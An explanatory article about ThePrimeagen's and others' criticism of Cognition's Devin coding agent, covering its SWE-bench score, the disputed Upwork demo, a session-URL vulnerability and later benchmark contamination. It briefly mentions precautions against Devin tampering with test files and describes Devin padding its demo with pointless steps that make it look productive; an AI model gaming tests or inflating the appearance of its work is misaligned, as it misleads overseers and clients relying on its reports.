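# ThePrimeagen's criticism of Devin and the claim of an AI software engineer

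## The Devin announcement and ThePrimeagen's first response

Devin is a coding agent, a language model that repeatedly uses a command line, a code editor and a web browser, and acts on the results. The startup Cognition announced it on 12 March 2024 as "the first AI software engineer" and put it on general sale that December. Programmers immediately began arguing over whether it deserved that title. One of them was Michael Paulson, known online as ThePrimeagen, who published a video about Devin the day after the announcement, later took up the criticism of one of Cognition's demos, and eventually used Devin himself.

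Paulson said in a March 2025 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for ThePrimeagen*) that he had spent ten years at Netflix, mostly building tools for other developers. He started streaming on the live-video site Twitch in 2018, first playing Fortnite for a charity drive and then programming three nights a week, often until two in the morning. He took the name ThePrimeagen from the final villain of a Nintendo game, and returned to it when he grew tired of how pretentious the tech world had become. He became a full-time streamer in April 2024, so he made his first Devin video during the last weeks of his engineering job.

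Much of what he publishes is commentary on articles and videos. He reads or watches them live on Twitch, stopping to comment, and then posts the recorded segments on his YouTube channel ThePrimeTime. The coding-education charity freeCodeCamp, which interviewed him soon after he left Netflix, said he streamed to more than 1,000 live viewers for a dozen hours a week. A typical video description, for *Jr Devs* (2025), links to the blog post under discussion and to a forum where viewers can suggest material. The format makes him awkward to cite, because he argues aloud and mostly in response to whatever is on the screen.

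### What Cognition announced

In *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, Cognition's chief executive, Scott Wu (2024), described an agent with a shell for running commands, a code editor and a browser, all in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment). He called this "everything a human would need to do their work". He also wrote that Devin could plan across thousands of decisions, learn over time and fix its own mistakes. Users, he wrote, could follow its progress live and correct it.

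Seven demos followed. In the first, Devin followed a blog post to run an image generator and produce pictures with hidden messages. In the second, it built a website for the Game of Life, a classic simulation of cells on a grid, added features as the user asked for them and put the site online. It also debugged an open-source book on competitive programming and, given only a link to a research repository, set up further training of a language model. In two more demos, it handled an issue (a bug report or feature request on the code-hosting site GitHub) given only a link, and fixed a logarithm bug in sympy, a Python algebra library. The last demo showed a job from the freelance site Upwork, which involved running a computer-vision model and compiling a report.

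These tasks vary widely, but Cognition chose all of them, and Wu did not say how many attempts failed, apart from the benchmark result.

In its launch post on X, Cognition (2024) said Devin had resolved a record 13.86% of the issues in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues. As further proof, it said Devin had passed "practical engineering interviews from leading AI companies" and completed real jobs on Upwork.

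The interview claim has the least support of these. Cognition named no company, question or pass mark, and Wu left the interviews out of his longer post the same day. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a software engineer named Sullivan dismissed the claim, saying Devin had been trained on the answers to the puzzle questions big tech firms ask. That was a guess about the training data, and the "practical" interviews may not have involved puzzles. Still, nobody outside the company could check it. Devin was in early access, behind a waitlist.

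### How a coding agent works

The AI tool most programmers knew at the time was GitHub Copilot. In its original form, it completes code by suggesting the next few words or lines based on the surrounding text, which the programmer can accept, edit or ignore. It doesn't run the code or get feedback on whether it worked. ThePrimeagen had early access to Copilot from Nat Friedman, then the head of GitHub, and told the Lex Fridman Podcast that his mind was "absolutely blown" when it first predicted an if statement correctly. He later found that he kept introducing bugs with it because he thought less carefully about code he was reading than about code he was writing.

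An agent starts from a task. Cognition had not explained how it built Devin, as Freethink's *Startup unveils "world's first" complete AI software engineer* noted, but the general design of such systems is simple enough to lay out:

1. The user describes the job and points the agent to a repository, the store that holds a project's code.
2. Software around the language model passes it the task, together with the actions available: open a file, run a command, load a web page.
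3. The model writes out an action, and the software carries it out in the sandbox.
4. The result, perhaps the text of a file or an error message, goes into what the model reads next.
5. The model writes the next action, and so on until it reports the job finished, hits a limit or the user steps in.

In the sympy demo, Devin set up the project's environment, reproduced the faulty logarithm, wrote a fix and tested it. A programmer with a completion tool would have done all of that personally, with some help typing the fix. According to AI Engineer (2024), an account of how Cognition built Devin, programming suits this kind of loop because each step produces information that helps determine the next.

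This loop can only correct errors that produce a visible failure, such as a crash or a failed test. If the user described the wrong feature, or the fix will cause trouble for whoever maintains the code later, the agent gets no error message to act on.

### Three readings of the label

The term "AI software engineer" doesn't specify how much of an engineer's job Devin does. On the weakest reading, Devin is a tool that an engineer operates. The evidence for that would be engineers getting more done with Devin than without it, after counting the time they spend writing instructions and fixing its output.

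A stronger reading of the claim is that Devin works as a supervised junior colleague, taking whole tasks from an engineer who then reviews the work. A single completed task is little evidence for this. A buyer would want to know how often Devin succeeds on ordinary tasks that Cognition had not picked, and how much time supervision takes, since delegating a task wastes time if checking the work takes longer than doing it. Employers accept that loss with human juniors because juniors improve, so it would also matter whether Devin did.

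The strongest reading of the claim is that a company could use Devin to replace one of its engineers. Showing this would require evidence from months of work that no engineer checked, including the parts of the job before and after coding. One reader of *On Devin* (2024), an essay by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, commented that writing correct code to a specification is "the relatively easy part of software engineering". The reader thought the hard part was deciding what the code should do for a customer who has only a vague idea and keeps contradicting it.

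Cognition's own words support all three. Wu called Devin a "teammate" that could build alongside the user or complete tasks "for you to review", which implies a human reviewer. He also wrote that engineers would be free for "more interesting problems", which implies they would still have work. But he closed with the heading "Hire Devin", and Cognition also cited interviews Devin had passed and jobs it had completed, as a human candidate would on a CV. In its list of blog posts, Cognition introduced Devin as "the world's first fully autonomous AI software engineer". That description is compatible with human review if "autonomous" means only that nobody steps in between the assignment and the result, but I doubt many readers would take it that way.

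After the launch, it remained ambiguous whether Devin was meant to replace engineers or work alongside them. Lenny's Newsletter later published an interview with Wu titled *How Devin replaces your junior engineers with infinite AI interns*, but introduced Devin as an agent "designed to function as a junior engineer" on a team.

The benchmark and the Upwork job, the evidence available in March 2024, are at least partly relevant to whether Devin could work as a colleague. Cognition published no comparison of engineers working with and without Devin, which would be needed to judge it as a tool. It also published nothing on the months of unsupervised work that Devin would have to do to replace an engineer.

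### "Meet Devin"

ThePrimeagen published his response, "Meet Devin - The End Of Programmers As We Know It", on 13 March 2024. In the description, he noted that he had recorded it live on Twitch and linked to a post on X by an account called Trash Dev. The rest of the description contains sponsors and links to his other channels.

No transcript of the video or reliable report quoting it has turned up, so it is unclear what he showed on screen, which of Cognition's claims he doubted, and what he conceded. Attributing a particular argument to him on that date would require the recording as evidence.

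Cognition published its technical report on the benchmark on 15 March, two days after the video. Unless ThePrimeagen had private access to Devin, which nothing suggests, he was responding to the launch material and other people's posts about it.

The video's title is probably a joke, or at least not a sincere forecast. In the freeCodeCamp interview, recorded after he had left Netflix, he argued that AI would create more developer jobs than it destroyed. A year after the video, he told the Lex Fridman Podcast that one of the things he really disliked about AI was people announcing that "the end is nigh" and telling young people to stop programming. He made these statements later, so they can't settle what he meant at the time. He also conceded in the same interview that programming as a hard skill would become unnecessary "way, way down the road". He may not have written the title himself,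 since he works with an editor, Flip, with whom he splits the YouTube income.

He was not hostile to AI tools in general at the time, either. He said in March 2025 that he had used Copilot until about six months earlier, so he was still using it when Devin came out. Fridman said he had "ranted" about Devin, "full of rage". ThePrimeagen did not dispute this and began his answer by saying that the people who run Devin are "extremely nice". The exchange covers his commentary up to 2025 as a whole, so it is weak evidence for the tone of the first video.

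### Other responses in the same weeks

Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, wrote that Devin's demo was the first of any agent that seemed to him to reach human level and work reliably. But a demo can't establish reliability, because a recording of a success doesn't show how often the agent fails. Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, had better grounds for his praise. He wrote that these were not just cherry-picked demos and that Devin was, in his experience, "very impressive in practice". However, a reader of *On Devin* pointed out that Collison had invested in Cognition, and Wu thanked Collison by name for his support right after announcing the company's $21 million funding round.

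The Bloomberg reporter Ashlee Vance also tried Devin. According to Freethink, he found that it built a website from scratch in five to ten minutes and seemed well ahead of other coding assistants in many respects. His account is more useful than Collison's because he is a reporter and describes a task. But a new website is a favourable case, since there is no existing code to understand or break.

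Mowshowitz, writing on 18 March, began by assuming that all demos are "supremely cherry-picked". But Collison's word, Vance's article and a half-hour session by the developer Mckay Wrigley persuaded him that Devin was a large step beyond earlier agents. He worried about the parts of an engineer's job that the demos left out. He thought an AI would be reluctant to tell a manager that a project was a bad idea, and would write code with little regard for whoever had to maintain it. He put full automation of software engineering at least three to five years away, which he said was not very many years.

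He also wrote, mistakenly, that Devin could do real Upwork jobs 13.8% of the time. That figure was Devin's SWE-bench score, and Cognition had published no success rate for Upwork. He confused the two claims within a week of the launch, while writing about it at length, so many casual readers probably did too.

Gergely Orosz made the most developed sceptical case in *Is the "AI developer" a threat to jobs*, a 20 March issue of his newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer. He attributed the choice of label to competition from Copilot, which already had 1.3 million paying developers at around $20 a month, a price he thought very hard to compete with. He argued that one more assistant would give nobody a reason to switch, so startups needed "outlandish claims" to get attention, and claiming to replace engineers outright was one of the few left. Devin itself seemed to him "more a copilot". A developer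 writing on catalins.tech, in *First AI Developer*, reached much the same view from the demos alone, and expected "another tool in our toolbox" even if Devin worked exactly as shown.

The commercial argument explains the label well, but it doesn't show that the label is false, since a company with a strong incentive to exaggerate may still have built what it describes. Orosz also observed that Devin had apparently built no part of Cognition's own website, but this is only weak evidence. He relied on the SWE-bench benchmark to judge what Devin could do. He restated Devin's 13.86% score as about one issue in seven, and supposed that a junior engineer would resolve at least as many and a senior engineer nearly all seven. He had no measurements of human engineers on those issues, and the comparison depends heavily on what SWE-bench counts as resolving one.

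## What the 13.86% SWE-bench score measured

SWE-bench counts an issue as resolved if the system's change applies to the project's code and then passes every test for that issue, and nobody reads the code. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses two kinds of test. Some fail on the old code and pass after a correct fix. The others are regression tests, which pass before and after a correct fix and check that the change hasn't broken anything else. The median issue has 51 regression tests, and a change that fails even one test gets no partial credit.

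SWE-bench draws its tasks from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) to 12 popular Python projects. A pull request qualified only if the project had accepted it, it resolved a GitHub issue, and it came with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it. That left 2,294 tasks. The average issue is 195 words long and the average project has 438,000 lines of code, while the human fix changes about 33 lines, so much of the difficulty lies in finding which lines to change.

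### One issue from start to finish

Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) includes several of Devin's attempts. One was to fix a bug in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. Cognition copied the project as it stood before the maintainers' fix and deleted all later history so Devin couldn't look up the answer. It then gave Devin the issue text with a standard prompt and no further help.

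The fix proposed in the issue text was to save the value of a variable just before a function returned. Devin added that line exactly as described, but it was wrong because the program had not yet defined the variable at that point. Devin then copied some test code from the issue into the project's test file, ran it and got errors. It corrected the line, ran the test again successfully, and stopped.

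Cognition then restored the original test files, in case Devin had tampered with them, and saved Devin's other edits as a patch. It applied the patch to the project, added the maintainers' own tests, which Devin had not seen, and ran them. All the tests passed, so the issue counted as resolved.

A model that had to answer in one go would probably have submitted the broken first version. But this issue was a favourable case for an agent because it included a suggested fix and a way to test it.

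### 79 out of 570

To save time, Cognition ran Devin on 570 issues, a random quarter of the benchmark, with a 45-minute limit per issue. Devin resolved 79 of them, or 13.86%.

A different random sample would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error of a proportion is √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.1386 × 0.8614/570), or about 1.4 percentage points. Two standard errors either way give a 95% range of roughly 11% to 17% for Devin's score on the full benchmark, so reporting the score to two decimal places overstates its precision.

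The other 491 attempts failed for various reasons. One task was to add a new option to all of scikit-learn's dataset loaders. Devin added it to several, missed two, and got no credit. On a sympy issue, it edited the wrong class and changed only one of the four comparison operators that needed changing, which Cognition conceded was "quite far from being correct". On an issue in Django, a web framework, the hidden test required the exact wording of an error message that Devin had no way to know, so a human engineer could only have passed by luck.

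Cognition also gave Devin 100 issues along with the tests used to score them, and Devin resolved 23. With so few issues, the true rate could be from about 15% to 31%. Cognition said this result was not comparable with other SWE-bench scores, but defended the set-up as realistic because programmers often write a test first and then the code to pass it. The improvement suggests that Devin failed some of the original issues because it didn't know exactly what the fix had to do. It still failed 77 issues when it could check its work against the scoring tests.

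Cognition reported that 72% of Devin's successful runs took more than ten minutes, and offered this as evidence that repeated attempts helped. This is weak evidence without the times of the failed runs, since Devin may have been slow.

Cognition published its scoring code and Devin's edits, so the score is much easier to check than the company's claim about job interviews. Outsiders could rescore the edits, but they could not run Devin again.

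### The comparison with earlier models

In the announcement, Wu compared the 13.86% with a previous best of 1.96%, and added that even models told which files to edit had reached only 4.80%. Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, got both of the earlier scores. On 570 issues, it would have resolved about 11 and 27 at those rates, compared with Devin's 79, and sampling error can't explain gaps that large.

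However, the announcement's footnote is partly wrong about the comparison. Wu wrote there that Devin was unassisted, "whereas all other models were assisted". The 4.80% score was assisted, as were the two others that the technology news site Slashdot listed, 3.97% for SWE-Llama-13b and 1.74% for GPT-4. But the headline 1.96%, which Claude 2 scored when a search tool chose the files, was unassisted. Anyone who believed the footnote would think Devin had scored about seven times as high as an assisted model. Andres Gomez Sarmiento, quoted in *On Devin*, found the results "even more impressive" because of the footnote. Cognition labelled both baselines correctly in its technical report three days later, so careless wording seems the most likely explanation.

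More seriously, neither baseline came from an agent. Jimenez and colleagues had Claude 2 write a single patch from whatever files it received, and it couldn't run any code. For the 1.96% score, a keyword search, BM25, picked the files. At the setting used, it found at least one of the files that needed editing in only about 35% of issues, so Claude 2 usually lacked the relevant code. More than half of its patches couldn't be applied to the project and failed before any test ran. Devin, by contrast, could open any file and edit it directly.

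A good part of the difficulty is finding where to edit the code. When Jimenez and colleagues cut the right files down to the lines around the correct edit, Claude 2's score rose from 4.8% to 5.93%, and the newer Claude 3 Opus reached 9.39%. Opus could not run code or retry, but with this very large hint it scored about two-thirds as high as Devin.

Cognition acknowledged that neither baseline was strictly comparable and charted the higher, assisted scores. That was reasonable, but the comparison needed another agent. Princeton soon released SWE-agent, an open-source system that searches files, edits them and runs tests. E2B's directory entry *SWE-agent*, which promotes the system as an alternative to Devin, gives its score on the full benchmark as 12.3%. This is within Devin's margin of error, so the benchmark gives little reason to think Devin was better.

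| System | How it got the files | Could run code and retry | Issues resolved | Equivalent out of 570 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2, unassisted | keyword search | no | 1.96% | about 11 |
| Claude 2, assisted | told which to edit | no | 4.80% | about 27 |
| SWE-agent | searched for them | yes | 12.3% | about 70 |
| Devin | searched for them | yes | 13.86% | 79 |

Most of the jump probably came from putting a model in a well-designed loop. Cognition deserves credit for doing this early, but others soon used the same method.

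### ThePrimeagen on the figure

No recording or transcript has turned up of ThePrimeagen discussing the 13.86% score. He didn't mention it when he talked about Devin on the Lex Fridman Podcast.

Two of his remarks there are fairly close to the subject. He said the ideal would be to hand an agent small bugs from the backlog, the tickets "that no one ever does", and come back to find them fixed. When Fridman showed him a survey on whether AI can handle complex tasks, he replied that people don't have a good grasp of what is complex in programming. Neither remark is about a benchmark, so neither supports attributing to him the argument that the score disproved Cognition's label.

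### Whether an 86% failure rate refutes the label

SWE-bench issues resemble the backlog tickets that ThePrimeagen had in mind. At Devin's rate, an engineer who handed over seven of them would get about one correct fix back. The benchmark's hidden tests identify the correct one, but in ordinary work those tests usually don't exist yet, because whoever fixes a bug tends to write its test at the same time. The engineer would have to review all seven changes and then redo six of them. This is a serious objection to calling Devin a colleague, let alone a replacement for one. It matters less if Devin is only a tool, since an engineer can choose which tasks to try it on.

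There are reasons not to read the failure rate too literally. Jimenez and colleagues did not measure how many of these issues a human working alone in an unfamiliar project would resolve in 45 minutes. That figure might be well below the near-perfect score Orosz imagined for a senior engineer. Some of the tests were also unfair, as the Django example shows.

Devin's admirers cared more about how much the score had improved than how high it was. A commenter called Deedy, also quoted in *On Devin*, called the 13% "actually incredible". A single release had nearly tripled the best assisted model's score, with a method that clearly had room for improvement. This was good evidence that scores would keep rising. Anyone who took 13.86% as a sign that coding agents didn't work was badly wrong about the next two years.

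But Cognition claimed that Devin was already an AI software engineer, and was inviting companies to hire it. For that claim, Devin's success rate at the time matters more than how quickly scores were improving, and a rate of one in seven doesn't support it.

Even a much higher score would have left a lot of an engineer's job untested, including objecting to bad projects and writing maintainable code, both concerns Mowshowitz raised in *On Devin*. Every SWE-bench issue is a problem that somebody had already chosen to fix, and for which a fix exists. Engineers also have to design new systems and deal with failures in running software. Because each issue starts afresh, the score doesn't measure whether an agent gets better at working on a particular project over several months.

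The benchmark is harder than real software work in one respect, because the agent can't ask anyone what they meant. On the job, a reviewer who wanted different wording in Django's error message would have said so, and the fix would have taken a minute.

### SWE-bench since 2024

Coding agents passed 13.86% long ago, and the benchmark turned out to have flaws. OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 issues from SWE-bench. The reviews found tests that rejected correct fixes, issue descriptions too vague to identify one solution, and tests that failed because of the computer's set-up. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up subset of 500 issues. Cognition had tested Devin on the original version, so the score probably understates what Devin could do, though it is unclear by how much.

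SWE-bench Verified became the standard score reported in model launches. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. These scores can't be compared directly with Devin's, because Verified uses a selected set of 500 issues. OpenAI then stopped reporting Verified scores and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

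One reason was that many faulty tests had survived the cleaning. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 issues that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and they found material faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 issues, which is 16% of the whole set. One test, for example, required a helper function with a particular name that the issue never mentioned. If nobody could pass any of the faulty issues honestly, the highest legitimate score would be around 84%, which the best models had almost reached.

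The other reason was contamination, meaning that the models' training data had included the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to test for this. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some issues. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only an issue's ID.

Cognition had raised this possibility in 2024, acknowledging that Devin's underlying models would have trained on data from the same projects. It removed the later code history and inspected the successful runs by hand for signs that Devin had found answers online. Neither precaution rules out an answer that a model remembered from training. But Jimenez and colleagues had found that most of the models they tested did about as well on fixes from 2023 onwards as on older ones, which suggests that memorization was a smaller problem then. Claude 2,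 for instance, scored 4.23% on the newer issues and 4.87% on the older ones.

OpenAI recommended a successor called SWE-Bench Pro. In July 2026, it withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimating that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken too. By then, the best score on Pro's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026).

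Laboratories still publish such scores. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI attached a note about memorization to its Pro score when it launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and that Anthropic did much the same for Claude Opus 4.7. Both companies also reported results on internal benchmarks that outsiders cannot check.

Cognition now uses other tests. In July 2026, *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues) introduced the company's latest coding model and reported scores of 77.8% on SWE-Bench Multilingual, a variant that goes beyond Python, and 81.5% on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at the command line. On FrontierCode, Cognition's own benchmark, the model scored 42.3%, behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

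Scores are also much lower on code that isn't public. Specific Labs licensed private codebases from businesses for *Introducing Real-SWE* (September 2026) and set tasks such as correcting bills and calculating taxes. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored highest, at 38.8%. Real-SWE has only ten tasks, and they may be harder than the public ones, so memorization may not explain the whole gap.

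## The Upwork demo, the Internet of Bugs video and ThePrimeagen's reaction

SWE-bench uses hidden tests to check Devin's work, whereas a client on the freelance site Upwork judges the work and pays if it is good enough. Cognition's claim about Upwork was therefore potentially better evidence for the "AI software engineer" label than the benchmark score, because a paying stranger has no reason to flatter Cognition.

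A freelance job is normally complete when the work does what the client asked for and the client has accepted it and paid. Cognition's descriptions of Devin's work implied this to different degrees. In the announcement, Wu wrote that the company had "tried giving Devin real jobs on Upwork" and that "it could do those too", which might mean only that Devin was capable of the work. In the launch post, Cognition went further and said Devin had completed such jobs. The strongest claim was in the description of the demo video, "Devin's Upwork Side Hustle", where Cognition invited viewers to "Watch Devin make money taking on messy Upwork tasks!" Carl Brown, a veteran developer, called that line a lie on his YouTube channel, Internet of Bugs (2024).

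### The job and the prompt

The client was Felipe, who runs a YouTube channel called Computer Vision Engineer. *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying*, an article on the game-art site 80 Level, reproduced his posting. He wanted to "make inferences" with the models in a certain repository, which means running already trained models on new data. The deliverable would be "detailed instructions on how to do it" using an EC2 instance, a virtual computer rented from Amazon, and he also asked for an estimate. He had been unable to find versions of the required software that worked together, so he needed the instructions to solve that problem.

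Cognition gave Devin only the first sentence of the posting and told it to "figure it out". Devin wrote code to run a model, sampled the resulting data and compiled a report. Felipe wanted to run the models himself, so a report on Devin's run was of little use to him and was not what he had asked for.

This mismatch is strong evidence against Cognition's claim but hardly any against Devin's abilities, because Devin never received the sentence about instructions. It might well have written them, since an agent that has just set up a project has a record of every command it ran, but the demo doesn't show whether it could.

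Cognition had not hidden the prompt. Mowshowitz mentioned it in March, but he took "figure it out" as a sign of how little help Devin needed, and did not ask what Cognition had left out.

There is also no sign that the other two conditions were met. The demo doesn't show Felipe hiring Cognition, receiving anything from it or paying it. After Brown published his criticism, Felipe made a video titled "Devin didn't solve my computer vision project". He is the best witness on whether the client accepted the work. Devin may have completed other Upwork jobs that Cognition did not film, since the launch post used the plural "jobs". But Cognition named no other client and showed no payment, so outsiders can assess only the filmed job.

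Cognition also chose the job. Devansh, a machine-learning engineer whose article 80 Level drew on, noticed the words "road damage" in the search box in the video and concluded that Cognition had picked a task to show Devin at its best. The search term alone doesn't prove that, because someone may have typed it just to find the posting again for the recording, but it does suggest that Devin wasn't taking jobs as they came up. 80 Level reasonably replied that companies often choose the examples in their promotional videos. The choice would matter more if Cognition had claimed a success rate on Upwork.

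### Carl Brown's criticism

When freeCodeCamp interviewed Brown in 2026, he had worked as a developer for more than 37 years, at Amazon, IBM, Sun Microsystems and several startups. He went through Cognition's recording frame by frame for his 25-minute video, "Debunking Devin", which came out on 9 April 2024, four weeks after Devin's launch. About 540,000 people have watched it, more than twice as many as have watched any other video on his channel.

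Before turning to what Devin did, Brown spent more than six minutes on what the job would have required, including the details that someone would have had to settle with Felipe first. Upwork has no formal stage for settling them, so a human freelancer has to find a way to do it. In the demo, Cognition's staff defined the task for Devin. Devin's not having done that work weakens the case for calling it an AI software engineer more than any bug in the code does. Brown had already made a video arguing that communication is the most important part of software work.

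#### Devin's own errors

At one point in the demo, Devin seems to find and fix errors in the code from GitHub. Brown compared the recording with the repository and found that the file on screen wasn't there, which anyone can check. That Devin created the file itself is an inference, though a fairly safe one, since it was writing new code for the task. Stephanie Palazzolo of the technology news site The Information covered the video in *When Does 'Fake It Till You Make It' Just Become 'Faking It'?* (2024) and wrote that Devin had "likely" created the bugs itself, while 80 Level stated this as fact.

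Brown put it more harshly, saying Devin was "making up errors, and then fixing them", which makes the debugging sound staged. But programmers spend much of their day fixing mistakes they have just made, and an agent that does this is working as designed. Wu even wrote in the caption that Devin "writes and debugs code to run a computer vision model", which is compatible with Devin debugging its own code. The problem is that viewers could easily think Devin had found faults in a stranger's project, which is harder and worth more to a client.

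#### The README

Brown found that the repository's README, the file that explains how to use the project, already contained the command Felipe needed, and that the command still worked after a one-line change. Running the model therefore required almost no new code. Devin wrote new code anyway, including a long-winded loop that read a file piece by piece, in the style of the older language C. Python has a simple built-in way to do this.

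This is the strongest point against Devin. Brown supported it by publishing an uncut screen recording of his own attempt. His claim that Devin "couldn't figure that out" goes a little beyond the evidence, because the demo is edited. Devin may have tried the README's command, hit an error and moved on in a part that Cognition cut. It is also odd that Felipe, who makes videos about computer vision, got stuck on software versions if the fix was so small, though it may have been small only for somebody with Brown's experience. Even so, a client hires an engineer to find the one-line change, and rewriting the code instead leaves the client with more to maintain.

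#### Six hours or more

Brown worked out from the timestamps beside Devin's messages that the job had taken at least six hours and maybe more than a day, though the edited video made it look quick. His own attempt took about 36 minutes. He described this as a twelfth of Devin's time, which would put Devin at a little over seven hours.

The comparison is only rough. 80 Level wrote that Brown had answered "the real question", meaning Felipe's, in about 30 minutes, but Brown said he was replicating Devin's results. He did not produce the instructions for Amazon's cloud. He had also studied the demo closely beforehand, so he knew what he was aiming for. The message timestamps show how long Devin's session lasted, which may include hours when Devin was waiting for a person to respond.

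A more basic objection to treating slowness as a failure is that six hours of an agent's time may cost a client less than 36 minutes of an engineer's, provided nobody has to watch the agent. Cognition didn't publish how much human time the demo took, and Brown couldn't measure it. His timing refutes the impression that Devin was fast, but it doesn't show whether Devin would have been worth using.

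#### Pointless steps

Brown closed his analysis with a list of things that made Devin look competent without achieving anything. One command took the first five lines of a file and then the last five of those, which gives the same five lines. This is trivial by itself, and plenty of human programmers type clumsy commands. Brown objected to the overall effect on viewers who can't read code, who saw a long plan with items steadily ticked off and couldn't tell that most of the work was unnecessary. "It makes it look like Devin accomplished a lot of stuff", he said, in a passage Tangermann quotes in *The "First AI Software Engineer" Is Bungling the Vast Majority of Tasks*.

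### Whether Cognition lied

Brown said the lie was in the video's description, where Cognition promised that viewers would see Devin make money. He was right that the video didn't show this. Calling it a lie also implies that Cognition knew the claim was false, and he had no direct evidence of that, such as an internal message. But a company knows whether it has been paid, so an honest mistake is hard to imagine, except perhaps by a marketing employee who hadn't asked. I doubt that Cognition meant the line as banter, despite the title's joke about a "side hustle", because the company was presenting Upwork jobs as serious evidence elsewhere on the same day.

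He said he also made the video because many people had repeated the claim without checking it, which had led many non-technical people to believe that AI might soon replace programmers. He ended by urging companies to tell the truth about their products, and journalists and influencers to check such claims before repeating them.

Brown was not hostile to AI coding tools. In the title of an earlier Internet of Bugs video, he wrote that Devin "*is* really cool", though not a software engineer. In later videos he learned to program with GitHub Copilot and had four AI systems build the same web server. He titled another video "ChatGPT-O1 Changes Programming as a Profession. I really hated saying that."

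### The best defence of the demo

Brown gave Devin some credit, calling what it had done "kind of impressive". He objected to it "in the context of what an Upwork job should have been" and of the claims about payment. He also wrote that he wouldn't have bothered to debunk the demo if Cognition had described it truthfully.

Unlike the completion tools that most programmers knew in early 2024, Devin took a vague instruction and a repository it had not prepared for, set up the software, ran into errors and carried on until it had output. In a post that Mowshowitz quoted, Perplexity chief executive Aravind Srinivas praised the demo and added that the systems to aim for are ones that can try a plan, look at the results, plan again and repeat until they succeed. The Upwork demo shows Devin doing this, even if it introduced every bug itself. Earlier agents were notorious for getting stuck.

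Felipe couldn't get the software versions to work together. Devin got a model from the project to run, so it may have solved that part of his problem, but it never explained to him how.

This defence supports a much smaller claim than Cognition made. An accurate caption would have said that Devin got an unfamiliar vision model running, slowly and by a roundabout route, with very little instruction. Many engineers would have found that interesting, but it would not have persuaded many people that Devin could earn a living. In March, Orosz had said that Devin felt like a "heavily work-in-progress prototype".

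### ThePrimeagen's reaction

No recording, transcript or reliable report of ThePrimeagen's reaction to Brown's video has turned up, so the reaction's title and date are unknown. It is also unknown whether he agreed with Brown about the README, the hours or the accusation of lying. Brown blamed both Cognition and the people who repeated its claims, but there is no evidence of how ThePrimeagen divided the blame, or whether he thought other video makers deserved any.

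ThePrimeagen's known video from the launch, "Meet Devin", can't include his reaction to "Debunking Devin" because he published it on 13 March, 27 days before Brown's video appeared. Anyone who finds a recording of his reaction will have to separate his comments from Brown's, since he may not endorse every point he lets pass without comment.

### Cognition's reply

No direct answer from Cognition to Brown's points has turned up either. Cognition could easily have given one by releasing the unedited session, which would have shown how long Devin really worked and whether it ever tried the README's command. It could also have named a client who had paid.

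The company seems to have become more modest for a while. On 18 April, nine days after Brown's video, Orosz published a newsletter issue titled *The Pulse #90: Devin reversing ambitious claims*. In the summary on The Pragmatic Engineer, he wrote that the "world's first AI developer" was toning down expectations and that an open-source tool had outperformed it. The timing makes Brown's criticism a plausible cause, but the new competition could also have caused the change, and Orosz doesn't connect it to either in his summary.

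Whatever Cognition toned down, Wu's sentence about real jobs on Upwork is still in the announcement on the company's website, above the same demo and with no correction. On 12 December, shortly after Devin went on general sale, Orosz (2024) reported in *The Pulse #118* that Cognition had doubled down on the "AI software engineer" label.

The original account of the demo also persisted. In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, published in January 2025, Husain, Flath and Whitaker were largely critical of Devin after using it themselves. They still introduced the demo as a video of Devin "independently completing an Upwork bounty", and later cited it as a reason to expect Devin to do well on new projects. They mentioned only in a footnote that Brown's video had decisively debunked the demo.

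## Devin in paid use and the argument over its name

Cognition put Devin on general sale on 10 December 2024 for $500 a month. A week earlier, it had invited customers to work with Devin "just as you would with human teammates", through Slack threads and code review comments. Orosz thought Devin looked less useful to a hands-on engineer than a code editor with AI built in, but he allowed that in large codebases it might do work that companies would otherwise give to interns or junior engineers. The price fits that comparison, since $6,000 a year is far less than a junior engineer costs but many times the price of an assistant such as Copilot.

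### The leaked session address

A feature called "Use Devin's Machine" let customers open the computer Devin was working on through a web address containing a random string. Anyone who discovered that address could change the code in the session, according to NVD's *CVE-2024-56083 Detail* (2024), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws. A screenshot on social media or a public stream could reveal the address. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-56083* (2024), the entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw 8.1 out of 10, which is high severity. The flaw affected Devin before 12 December, so Cognition fixed it within two days of the general release.

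ThePrimeagen very likely exposed the flaw. NVD doesn't name him, though it cites a YouTube video, a forum thread and a post by Cognition. Another vulnerability database, dbugs, credits the discovery in *Theprimetime* to a "researcher" with the name of his YouTube channel. The only explicit account is by an anonymous blogger, _blackentropy, who wrote in *Devin AI* that ThePrimeagen accidentally leaked the links while showing the feature, and that Cognition had to withdraw and patch it. The blog would be poor evidence by itself, but a database would be unlikely to list a programming entertainer's channel as a security researcher unless the flaw had come to light there.

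The fault was in the software Cognition built around Devin and is unrelated to how well Devin programs, but it would matter to a company deciding how much of its code to hand over.

### What ThePrimeagen got out of it

ThePrimeagen gave his fullest account of using Devin on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2025. He loved the idea of leaving an agent to work alone, but he kept shrinking the tasks because Devin did better on narrower ones. One such task was to add a single icon to a page, place it nicely and print a message when somebody clicked it. He said Devin couldn't do the task if his instructions were too detailed, but if they weren't detailed enough, "it just does weird things".

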